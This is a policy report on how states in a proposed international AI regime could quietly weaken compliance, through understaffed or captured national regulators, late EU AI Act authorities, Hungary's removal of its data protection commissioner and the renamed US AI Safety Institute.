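# How Members of an International AI Regime Could Backslide

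## What members would promise, and what counts as backsliding

An international AI regime is an agreement among states that sets rules for advanced AI and provides a body or procedure to check that members follow them. A member backslides when it complies less than it once did but stays in the regime and says that it complies. In open defection, by contrast, a state withdraws from the agreement, or breaks it and admits doing so. A backsliding member might still attend meetings but leave its AI regulator without staff, license any firm that applies, or omit some data centres from its reports.

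No binding regime of this kind exists as of December 2026, so nobody has observed a state backsliding from one. The evidence comes from treaty proposals, research on verification, the AI laws that some states already have, and the record of agreements on other matters such as nuclear material or money laundering. The members' duties described here come from proposals that no government has adopted.

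### Calls for a regime in 2026

Governments came closest on 21 September, when the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission, wanted companies to accept mandatory testing of frontier models, the most capable ones, before release. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not.

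Stanciuc paraphrases the last request as one for a body that would verify compliance. The signed text is weaker, because an institution could "enable" verification just by supplying methods for states to check one another, without inspecting them itself or being able to declare a member in breach. The leaders also asked others only to explore the idea.

At the close of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He said states could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council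 that states also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

Other initiatives this year are looser. Signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) affirm that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed a related Paris Call and promised shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), but the French safety group CeSIA objected that the call lacks enforcement power. In July, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organisation, whose purpose China describes as promoting co-operation and global governance (AsiaOne, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*). The UN's Global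 Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states together in Geneva the same month and will meet again in May 2027 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

### Three proposed designs

Researchers have gone further than governments, and three of their designs are detailed enough to show what a member would have to do.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning whole states with their laws and regulators, rather than firms or individual AI projects. National regulators would do most of the work, applying the regime's rules directly to developers. The proposal is modeled on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose safety standards states apply to their own airlines, and the Financial Action Task Force, which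 assesses states' measures against money laundering.

To apply pressure through trade, participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. In a stronger version, a state would have to write these bans into its own law to obtain certification. Sanctions usually fail because states must act together to impose them, but these would apply unless states acted together to avoid them. The proposal covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems built under direct state authority for military or intelligence purposes.

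The second design has a much more drastic aim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. The researchers believe such AI could cause human extinction if developers build it too early. The coalition would halt progress mainly by controlling compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models.

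Compute is measured in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations a computer performs, and the size of a training run is its total FLOP. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a state must report, license or stop a training run or a group of chips. As illustrative figures, Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. They would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second at peak. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

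A simple division connects the limit on runs with the limit on chips:

training time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 4×10^14 FLOP a second)

The figure of 4×10^14 assumes H100s running at 40% of their peak, since chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. It gives these times:

| Size of run | 16 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
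| 10^22 FLOP | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 495 years | 8 years | 29 days |

The limit of 16 chips therefore protects the upper threshold well, because a prohibited run would take about five years on them. But it does little to protect the lower threshold, because a run that needs approval could take under three weeks on 16 unmonitored chips, and someone could complete it without asking. These times are rough, and a developer could shorten them considerably by training with less precise numbers, which the chips process faster.

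To apply such limits, members would have to find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and give inspectors continuing physical access. They would also have to restrict research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

The third design is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group known for its scenarios of AI development. In it, the United States and China strike a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. The group says the plan is a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors give it, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to an interview with him (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Each country would regulate its own companies, with no single global regulator, and everyone could verify what the others were doing. AI companies would publish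 essentially everything about how they train models and what happens in their research clusters. The plan relies on the claim that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that states can declare.

Kokotajlo pictures continuing negotiation rather than a treaty that the parties sign before going home. Hundreds of officials on each side would stay in constant contact, somewhat as American and Soviet staffs did during the Second World War. That could help each side notice a change early. It would also make it harder to say afterwards exactly what each had promised, unless somebody wrote down the terms as they changed.

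### Five duties

The three designs would permit very different amounts of AI development, but the obligations they place on members overlap enough to group into five duties.

| Duty | Trager and colleagues | Scher and colleagues | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a working regulator | Certification depends on the state's oversight of its firms | Domestic agencies help to find chips; coalition authorities approve runs | Each state regulates its own companies |
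| License honestly | National regulators apply common minimum standards | Approval only for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Left to each state's regulation |
| Report compute | Optional registry of AI chips | Location of all significant groups of chips, old and new | Declaration of large data centres |
| Run nothing undeclared | Implied by licensing, for civilian AI only | No more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites | No secret research projects |
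| Enforce against one's own firms | National law, possibly with mandatory trade bans | Legal bans on large runs and on some research | Each state acts against its own companies, in view of the others |

A chip, data centre or training run is "declared" if it has been reported to the regime. How much each duty matters depends on the proposal. Jurisdictional certification depends almost entirely on the national regulator, because the international body would judge the state's oversight and would not normally deal with the firms directly. Under MIRI's agreement, a member with a mediocre regulator could still be fairly safe to deal with, provided that inspectors had access to every large group of chips. Plan A depends heavily on the second and fifth duties, because no higher body could correct the national authorities, and outsiders who saw a company break the rules would still need its government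 to act.

### Testing the definition

In this report, a member backslides when its compliance falls below a level it once reached, while it remains in the regime and still claims to comply. Others measure the decline against a recorded baseline, usually the member's level of compliance when it joined. The term comes from the study of rule-of-law backsliding, in which governments gradually weaken courts and other checks on their own power.

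Suppose a state joins with 100,000 H100-equivalents on its territory and declares 80,000. It has violated its duty to report from the first day, but it is not backsliding, because it never complied with that duty. The difference matters for detection (another party obtaining evidence that a member may be failing its obligations). Inspectors who compare a member with its own past will find 80,000 chips each year and see no sign of a violation. Only an independent count at the start would expose the false declaration. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary submission of chips for much the same reason, since they expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding some.

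A state may also lose an ability that it once had. For example, its regulator might open with 40 engineers but have only six left after two years because the firms offer them three times the salary. This is backsliding if the government keeps reporting that its oversight works as before, whatever its motive. If it tells the other members that it can no longer do the job, it has stopped claiming to comply and is asking for help. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose could provide some help by monitoring firms directly for states that want it. A state that never had a capable regulator belongs in the same category as the state that hid its chips, however good its intentions. Leaving out motive groups unlucky states with dishonest ones, but it is practical because outsiders can count engineers far more easily than they can establish what a minister intended.

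Lawful renegotiation doesn't count as backsliding. If members raise the prohibited size from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP by the agreed procedure, a state that then licenses a run of 5×10^24 keeps its promise, and the regime should record a new baseline. The case is harder when very few states control the procedure. Scher and colleagues would give decisions to an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China, partly because an agreement is easier to modify when fewer parties have to consent. Those two could loosen the rules for everyone, including themselves, without backsliding. Smaller members might reasonably feel cheated, but their complaint would be about how the agreement distributes power.

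The most difficult case is a member reinterpreting a vague rule. For example, an agreement might limit "a training run" to 10^24 FLOP without defining the phrase. A company plans to train a model in four stages of 6×10^23 FLOP each. When the country first joins, its regulator adds the stages together, gets 2.4×10^24 and refuses permission. Three years later, it treats each stage as a separate run and approves them all. Similarly, a government might move a project from a company to its defence ministry and declare that the project is no longer civilian. The text may support both the old and new readings, so a finding of non-compliance, the regime's formal decision that a member has broken its obligations, could well fail. The sensible test is to compare the member with its own earlier practice. If it applies the same words less strictly than it used to, it has backslid, whether or not a lawyer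 could prove a breach. The baseline therefore has to include how each member interprets the rules, as well as how many chips and staff it has. This test cannot be applied to a member that had no settled practice to begin with.

A state might also change nothing while the technology advances. Citing historical trends, Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite a tenfold fall every two years, which is almost the same rate. At the threefold rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 1.2×10^22 after four years, and a few months later it would drop below the level that requires approval. Training it on 16 H100s would take about 22 days after four years, compared with five years today. A single invention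 can make the fall steeper. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. They want to restrict research because they think that otherwise any tolerable system of verification would last only a few years.

A member that faithfully enforces the old thresholds throughout this period is not backsliding, because its compliance has not declined, though the result may be just as dangerous. This changes if the duty is tied to the technology. If a state promised a regulator able to test current models but keeps the same staff and equipment for four years, its compliance has fallen even though its budget stayed level. A good baseline would therefore record what the regulator can do, such as the share of large runs it can check, as well as its staff numbers.

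### Why stay and slip

A state that leaves would face heavy penalties at once. It would lose its certification under the scheme of Trager and colleagues, along with free access to the remaining members' markets and possibly to their chips. The MIRI proposal provides for sanctions and visa bans, then measures to disrupt a dangerous project if those fail. Plan A is even blunter and calls for the data centres built after the deal to be destroyed if the deal breaks down. Withdrawal also happens on a known date, so other governments can prepare for it.

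A state that backslides while remaining a member avoids most of the consequences of withdrawing for as long as the other members are unsure whether it is complying. It keeps its market access and still benefits from its rivals' restraint, which would probably end soon after an open withdrawal. It can also start with a small breach and see how the others respond. In some cases, backsliding begins without a decision by senior leaders. A finance ministry trims the regulator's budget, a trade ministry asks for leniency towards a large employer, and enforcement is well into decline before the head of government hears of it.

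A country in a hurry, however, has more reason to defect openly. Scher and colleagues worry about breakout, in which a country flouts the agreement and races to superintelligence with chips it already has, leaving others little time to respond. A government that expected to succeed within months would gain nothing from taking years to hollow out its regulator, leaving it in place while removing the staff, money, powers or independence it needs to act. Backsliding suits a state that wants a lasting commercial or military advantage and can wait for it. All of this is inference from the incentives in the proposals, whose penalties are untested. If members doubted that anyone would impose a trade ban on a large economy, open defection would look much less risky.

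### Can't or won't

Scholars of international law and politics have argued for three decades about why states fail to keep treaties. Their evidence comes from other regimes, since AI has none. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes observe that states generally intend to keep the agreements they sign, because governments negotiate terms they can accept and do not want to keep recalculating their interests. To explain failures, they look first to ambiguous treaty language, limits on what a government can make its citizens and companies do, and the time that large changes take. They recommend openness, help for governments that lack the capacity to comply, and patient settlement of disputes. They think sanctions are expensive and rarely of much use.

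George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accept that compliance is high but argue that this doesn't prove much, because states may have promised little. They focus on an agreement's depth, meaning how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. A promise to carry on as before needs no enforcement, but the deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating and the heavier the penalty needed to deter it. On this view, the good record of shallow treaties with weak enforcement doesn't show how a deep one would fare.

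Both accounts apply to AI, but to different parts of it. The regulator that loses its engineers and the dispute over what counts as a training run fit the account of Chayes and Chayes. A secret training run does not, because a state that hides thousands of chips is breaking the rules deliberately. Depth also varies between the designs. MIRI's agreement would be extremely deep, because leading developers were already training well above 10^24 FLOP when MIRI proposed to prohibit such runs. Certification could be shallow if the minimum standards only matched what the leading states already required, and the other members would then learn very little from a perfect record of compliance. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now advises the United States to regulate at home first and invite China to match it. A treaty made that way would initially require almost nothing new of the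 United States.

Ho and colleagues point out that people already invoke national competitiveness against AI regulation, and that this pressure may grow as AI progresses. A limit that didn't constrain a member when it joined could constrain it heavily five years later, even if the text hasn't changed. This seems the most plausible reason for a state to comply sincerely at first and then backslide, and it fits the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom better than that of their opponents. But unwillingness and incapacity call for different responses, and the other members could start with the easier one, which is to offer engineers and money to the failing regulator. If the government accepts, incapacity was probably a large part of the trouble. If it finds reasons to refuse, that is some evidence that it doesn't want to comply.

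## A national regulator that exists but cannot act

A government that finds its AI regulator inconvenient can usually leave it in place but remove its ability to act. Other members of the regime could still list the regulator as the national authority and invite its officials to meetings. This account of how that might happen is based partly on reasoning about incentives, and partly on evidence from states' existing AI laws and a dispute in European data protection law.

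### How to hollow out a regulator

The easiest way for a government to weaken its regulator is to leave posts vacant, because nobody has to decide anything. Suppose the founding law provides for 40 technical posts and the government has filled 18. The regulator's annual report can still truthfully list 40 authorised posts, but a team that small will mostly read the test results that companies send in rather than check them independently.

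Losing staff to industry can be harder to notice, because the regulator may replace everyone who leaves. If 20 people who have trained large models go to AI companies and 20 general civil servants replace them, the headcount doesn't change, but the regulator has lost the people who could tell when a company had chosen an easy test. The prospect of a job at an AI company may also influence those who stay, which is one route to regulatory capture.

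A government that wants to weaken its regulator without being noticed might freeze the regulator's budget rather than cut it, because a cut would normally appear in the public accounts. The regulator has to pay for compute and staff to test models, so if the number of models it must test doubles while its budget stays the same, it can spend only half as much on each.

Dismissing the regulator's head leaves every post and power intact, and a successor can start the next morning. But the successor and everyone below will now be less willing to risk using those powers.

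A government can also narrow the regulator's mandate, either by amending the law or through a minister's letter about priorities. A regulator that concentrates on fraud and deepfakes could publish more tests than before without examining whether any model helps people make biological weapons.

If a regulator never uses its powers, companies gradually stop worrying about the maximum fines in the statute. A regulator may also never receive usable powers, because legislatures often pass a general act and leave the details to later regulations. Until a ministry writes these, the regulator exists but has no procedures. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that only six of the 101 laws, guidelines and strategies they examined were binding regulations made under a statute, and only one of the six, in South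 Korea, belonged to a general AI law. A state that promised such powers on joining and never granted them would be in breach, though not backsliding.

### Weak starting points in twenty jurisdictions

The mapping by Schwab and colleagues is also the best available picture of what many states would bring to a regime. It covers 19 national jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, and the European Union as the twentieth. None has a developer at the frontier. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers went through official texts, accepting no summaries or news reports, and extracted provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas:

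- assessment of systemic risks
- evaluation of models and verification of claims about them
- prohibitions, with monitoring for breaches
- reporting of serious incidents

They coded each provision for features such as who bears the duty and how much legal force the provision has. A blank in their results marks a confirmed absence, meaning that they completed a search in that area and found nothing. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

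Of the 382 provisions found, 85 (22%) are in binding law that is in force. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those, and ten jurisdictions have none. Evaluation is the weakest area, with six binding provisions out of 136. Under 90 of the 136, the party that builds or uses the system may assess itself.

The researchers also listed 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI. They classed nine as dedicated AI regulators, but five of these have no enforcement powers: the UK's AI Security Institute and the Canadian, German, Indian and Australian institutes. The term "regulator" applies only loosely to these five, because their governments designed them to test models and give advice, rather than weakening them later. More broadly, eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

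The mapping is evidence that many states would join the regime from a low baseline. It is a single snapshot, so it cannot show decline, and some of these jurisdictions may well have stronger rules than they had three years ago. The sample also leaves out the United States and China, whose regulators would have the most powerful developers to supervise.

A second mapping in 2028 would reveal some forms of hollowing out and miss others, because Schwab and colleagues coded a body's legal powers but not its staff, budget or technical ability. A regulator could lose all its engineers and still be coded the same way. A body's legal powers can also understate its influence in practice. Japan has no binding provisions in the sample, but an expert there told the researchers that those who receive ministry guidance take it to mean "obey".

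### Late authorities in the European Union

Some EU members were late to name their AI regulators. The EU's AI Act required all 27 members to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems that are on sale or in use, and a notifying authority approves the organisations that certify such systems. According to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, most members were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Germany was among those that missed it (Kroet, 2025).

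The exact number depends on what one counts. Euronews (2025) pointed out that the Commission's public list contains only each state's single point of contact, the market surveillance authority that deals with the public and with other governments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, keeps an unofficial tracker of both kinds of authority.

| Date | What was counted | States, out of 27 | Source |
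|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | States on the Commission's list | 7 | ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) |
| March 2026 | Points of contact on the Commission's list | 8 | European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) |
| June 2026 | Both authorities named | 9 | Future of Life Institute |
| June 2026 | One authority named, or plans announced | 12 | Future of Life Institute |
| June 2026 | Neither authority named | 6 | Future of Life Institute |

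So about 20 states were late, and 18 had still not finished ten months after the deadline. Only five states are among both the eight on the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* and the nine on the tracker. Three of the Commission's eight were still waiting for a final national decision. Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta count as complete on the tracker but had a blank on the Commission's page.

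Germany has since caught up. Its Federal Network Agency took over on 29 July 2026, nearly a year late, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. Denmark's status is less clear. The tracker cites a Danish law in force since August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the country had not appointed its national supervisor. The newspaper may have meant only the transparency rules that had just begun to apply. The law firm CMS, by contrast, says in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that the states complied. Those 2,000 authorities probably include many existing inspectors of ordinary products, few of which can have much experience with AI.

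The delay matters less for frontier AI than these figures might suggest, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models centrally. It also isn't backsliding, but it shows that a binding law with a fixed deadline, in a union with its own court, was not enough to get most members to take even the first administrative step on time.

### Incapacity or choice

National procedure explains some of the delay. Hungary named its authorities by government decree and Ireland by statutory instrument, while Germany needed an act that passed through both chambers of parliament, so a state that acted quickly was not necessarily more committed. But procedure doesn't explain when a government starts. The German cabinet adopted its draft in February 2026, six months after the deadline, and consumer groups and regulators had been calling for an appointment since August 2025.

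Austria and Belgium had named neither authority by June 2026, though both are wealthy countries with experienced civil services. Austria even had an AI service desk inside its broadcasting and telecoms regulator, which was to become the supervisor under an official plan from 2023. These delays seem more likely to reflect low priority than inability. Governments may also have waited because the EU kept postponing parts of the AI Act.

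Some states that were late to name AI authorities were also late under an unrelated law. On 19 November 2026 the Commission sent formal letters to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland for failing to name all their authorities under the EU's deforestation rules, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). Bulgaria and Greece were also among the six states with no AI authority in June. Their lateness under both laws suggests a general administrative problem, or indifference to EU deadlines, more than hostility to AI rules. Malta had named its AI authorities but not all its deforestation ones, so its delay must have a more specific explanation.

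The four states have two months to reply. If they name the missing authorities by late January 2027, they could presumably have done so earlier. A reply with a plan and a request for help would make incapacity more plausible. Other members of an AI regime could also check whether the regulator had advertised posts at salaries engineers would accept, and whether it had asked the finance ministry for money and been refused.

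Enforcement can also be slow. The deadline for naming deforestation authorities was 30 December 2023, and the Commission took almost three years after that to open proceedings with those letters. It had less reason to hurry in that case because the EU had postponed the main duties on companies, but at the same pace it would send the first letters about missing AI authorities in June 2028.

### Independence on paper and in practice

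Hungary is one of the nine states with a complete entry on the tracker, so it looks better in the table than Austria, which has no authority at all. But Hungary's market surveillance authority is the Minister for Enterprise Development. The AI Act requires these authorities to act independently, impartially and without bias, and it is difficult to see how a minister could be independent of the government, or impartial about enterprises that the ministry exists to develop.

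Legal independence consists of guarantees in a statute, such as a fixed term for the head, a short list of grounds for dismissal and a ban on instructions from ministers. Practical independence is the regulator's ability to decide against the government, or against a large company, when the evidence calls for it. Legal independence is easy to check from abroad. Hungary's treatment of its data protection commissioner shows how a state can keep most of the legal guarantees while damaging practical independence.

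András Jóri took office as Hungary's data protection commissioner on 29 September 2008 for a six-year term. Hungarian law allowed the term to end early only on listed grounds, including resignation and a conflict of interest, and parliament needed a two-thirds majority to remove a commissioner. *EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*, published by Privacy Laws & Business, reports that Jóri had conducted high-profile investigations. Then Hungary adopted a new constitution, and a transitional clause ended the sitting commissioner's term when the constitution took effect. Jóri had to leave on 31 December 2011, almost three years early. The next day a new National Authority for Data Protection opened and took over the old files. The president had appointed its head, Attila Péterfalvi, on the prime minister's proposal.

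Much of this looked like an improvement on paper. The new law declared the authority fully independent, forbade it to take instructions and gave its head a term of nine years instead of six. Civil society groups were not reassured. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union recalled in *The Hungarian data protection authority was conceived in sin* that one institute had warned the government in advance that the Commission would take action.

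The Commission sent its first formal letter on 17 January 2012, 17 days after the removal. It complained that Hungary had forced Jóri out, that it had not consulted him about the new law, and that this law made it too easy to dismiss his successor. The Commission dropped the complaint about consultation after seeing documents from Hungary, and Hungary's parliament resolved the one about dismissal by amending the law that April. Hungary refused to give way on Jóri's removal and did not reinstate him.

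In court, Hungary argued that EU law protected only operational independence, meaning freedom from instructions in daily work, and that it mattered little who led the authority as long as it had that freedom. Hungary also argued that a state could choose a new institutional model and that a new model justified a new head. It added that Jóri had opposed the reform and did not want the new post.

In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the European Court of Justice rejected these arguments. It agreed that a regulator must be free from instructions, but held that this was not enough. If a government could end a regulator's term whenever it liked, the regulator might start to anticipate the government's wishes, which the Court called "prior compliance". The mere risk of political influence was enough to violate the rule. States could reorganise their regulators, but had to let the person in office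 finish the term, particularly when, as in this case, the old and new bodies had essentially the same tasks. Hungary also could not rely on its own constitution to excuse a breach of EU law.

The most useful feature of this reasoning for an AI regime is that the Commission only had to compare the date Jóri left with the date his term should have ended. It did not have to show that Péterfalvi had gone easy on anyone, or that the government had disliked a particular investigation. Evidence that someone has improperly influenced a regulator's decisions is very hard to obtain, especially for outsiders, whereas a shortened term is a matter of public record. A treaty that required fixed terms for the heads of national AI regulators would give other members a similarly simple test, though it would not catch a government that waited for the term to expire and then appointed an ally.

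This case closely fits the definition of backsliding, because Hungary removed its independent commissioner, stayed in the EU and denied any breach. Others detected the problem at once, but the Court did not rule until 8 April 2014, more than two years later, when Jóri's original term had less than six months left. The Court declared the breach and ordered Hungary to pay costs, but left Hungary to decide how to comply. An AI regime would probably have weaker enforcement than the EU, which has a permanent body to bring cases and a court whose rulings bind the members.

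### The renamed American institute

A government may also change its AI body's purpose. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute had been founded under the previous administration to develop tests for advanced models. The department made the center industry's main point of contact in government for testing. The center kept voluntary agreements with developers and evaluations of national security risks, such as models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The department also gave it the job of resisting foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome to American technology.

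A new administration announced a different policy, and no treaty obliged the United States to keep the old mandate, so the change was not backsliding in the sense used here. Critics could still reasonably call it a weakening of safety work.

If there had been a treaty, the answer would depend on its wording. The United States would probably still have met a duty to maintain a public body that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, since the center still tests them, but probably not a duty to keep that body separate from promoting the industry. If the treaty had recorded the institute's original mandate as part of the American baseline, dropping any of its subjects would have been a decline, even if the number of tests went up. Regimes should therefore record what these bodies do and ignore what they are called. Canada also renamed its safety institute, which is now the Advanced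 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, and Schwab and colleagues report that Canada's national strategy promises to expand it.

The American government could have weakened the original institute only so much. The institute worked through voluntary agreements and could not stop a release, so the government had no enforcement powers to take away from it.

### Counting what a regulator does

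If laws and names are poor guides, other members need figures on the regulator's work. The AI Act already requires EU states to report on the funding and staff of their national authorities, and a regime could ask for something similar. Three figures seem most useful, though a government that knew about them could improve each one without improving its regulator.

The number of filled technical posts per licensed developer measures whether a regulator's staff can keep up. Vacancies lower the ratio because it counts people instead of authorised posts. But the ratio can also rise when the number of developers falls. Suppose a regulator has 40 engineers for four developers, or ten each. Two years later it has 24 engineers, and mergers have left two developers, each larger than before. The ratio has risen to 12 although the regulator has lost 40% of its engineers. Governments can also inflate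 the ratio by relabelling lawyers as technical staff. Publishing the raw numbers, with years of relevant experience and the share of leavers who joined AI firms, would make it harder for either change to hide a loss of technical capacity.

A regulator can easily inflate its count of inspections. If it carried out 20 last year and 60 this year, it may have replaced long visits to the largest laboratories with short document checks at small companies. Better measures would be the share of the country's declared training compute that inspectors examined during the year and the number of unannounced visits. Even this share would miss anything that a developer had not declared.

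The third figure is how often the regulator uses its powers, such as demanding documents, ordering changes or imposing fines. A long run of zeros is suspicious, but it could also mean that companies are behaving well. The EU's AI Office, though not a national body, shows how these signs can conflict. It gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). That was a quick start, though a request for information is a mild use of power. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

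A more direct check would be to test the regulator itself. Visiting experts could plant a dangerous capability in a model, give the model to the regulator's staff, and see whether they find it and how long they take. Repeating the exercise every two years would measure ability much better than counting posts. A government could still borrow good engineers from a company for the visit, so the visitors should check who is on the payroll and come back unannounced.

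## Licensing that serves the firms being licensed

A regulator can have all the engineers and money it needs and still approve models it should refuse. Scholars call this capture when the regulated firms cause it by turning the regulator's decisions away from the public interest and towards their own. A captured regulator may be busy issuing licences and publishing guidance, so the staff numbers used to detect hollowing out could look healthy, and sending more engineers would not solve the problem. The evidence on capture comes from the study of regulation, interviews about AI policy, proposals for auditing AI companies, and two cases from aviation and nuclear power.

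### What counts as capture

The idea of regulatory capture owes most to the economist George Stigler, although he never used the phrase in his 1971 article, *The theory of economic regulation*, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. An industry with enough political power would try above all to keep out new competitors, because they would claim a share of any cash subsidy. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

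Stigler also thought one could infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. For example, he compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were higher where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. They were also higher where the roads were better, which one would expect even if no industry had influenced the rules, because better roads can bear heavier trucks.

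Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, consider this kind of inference far too easy. Almost any regulation makes somebody richer, so a search for winners will nearly always succeed. They also warn against relying on colourful quotations. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president that the new federal railway commission would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected.

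They define capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone alleging it should do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that others could dispute
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry worked for this change, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

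A motive alone is not enough to show regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss admit that their test may miss some real cases, but they think false accusations are much more common.

An AI regime could take its account of the public interest from the treaty. In ProMarket, Carpenter similarly proposes measuring policy against the intent of statutes. This would work well if governments had written the licensing standard independently. But if the largest developers had drafted it, a regulator could apply it perfectly and still serve their interests.

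Capture can make rules stricter or looser. Stigler had in mind strict rules, which protect established firms from competition. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened. The regime's other members have much more to fear from corrosive capture. If an AI regulator refused every small applicant and carefully tested the large ones, it would be unfair, but other members might be quite safe.

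### Six steps in a licence

A licence for a frontier model would probably involve an application, safety evidence, testing, a decision, conditions and renewal. No regulator has run such a licence for an international regime, so the weak points at each step are inferred.

A company that wants to release a new model might first argue that the model is only an update of a licensed one and so doesn't need a full application. If the regulator agrees, the company may avoid most of the other licensing steps.

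If the company has to apply, it submits safety evidence, most of which it has produced itself. It may have run 50 tests and reported the 30 that went well. A captured regulator would accept the partial results, or require only the tests the industry already likes to run. The regulator's own testing depends on the access the company provides. It would learn much less from two days with a version of the model that refuses dangerous requests than from a month with a version that has its safeguards removed.

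A regulator deciding whether to license a model must judge how much risk is acceptable. Junior staff might recommend refusal and a director might overrule them, perhaps after a call from the company's chief executive. If the regulator approves the model with conditions, the company will usually suggest the wording. A promise to take "reasonable measures" against misuse is much easier to keep than a promise to block a specific list of requests.

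Renewal may be the easiest step to weaken, because refusing it means withdrawing a product that people already use. The regulator could waive new tests whenever the company reports no important changes, and let the company decide which changes are important.

Each of these choices has a respectable justification, such as saving time or protecting trade secrets, so one generous waiver doesn't prove that the regulator is serving the firms it licenses. An outsider would need to see many waivers, compare them with the regulator's earlier practice, and find out who had asked for them.

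### How companies influence AI policy

The most detailed study of the channels of influence comes from the United States. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, including four in the EU and Britain, with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone then working for a general-purpose AI developer. They asked which policy outcomes might amount to capture and which channels companies were using. Interviewees mentioned six channels most often.

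| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose an arms race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying by trade associations |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Funding laboratories that also depend on companies for compute |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
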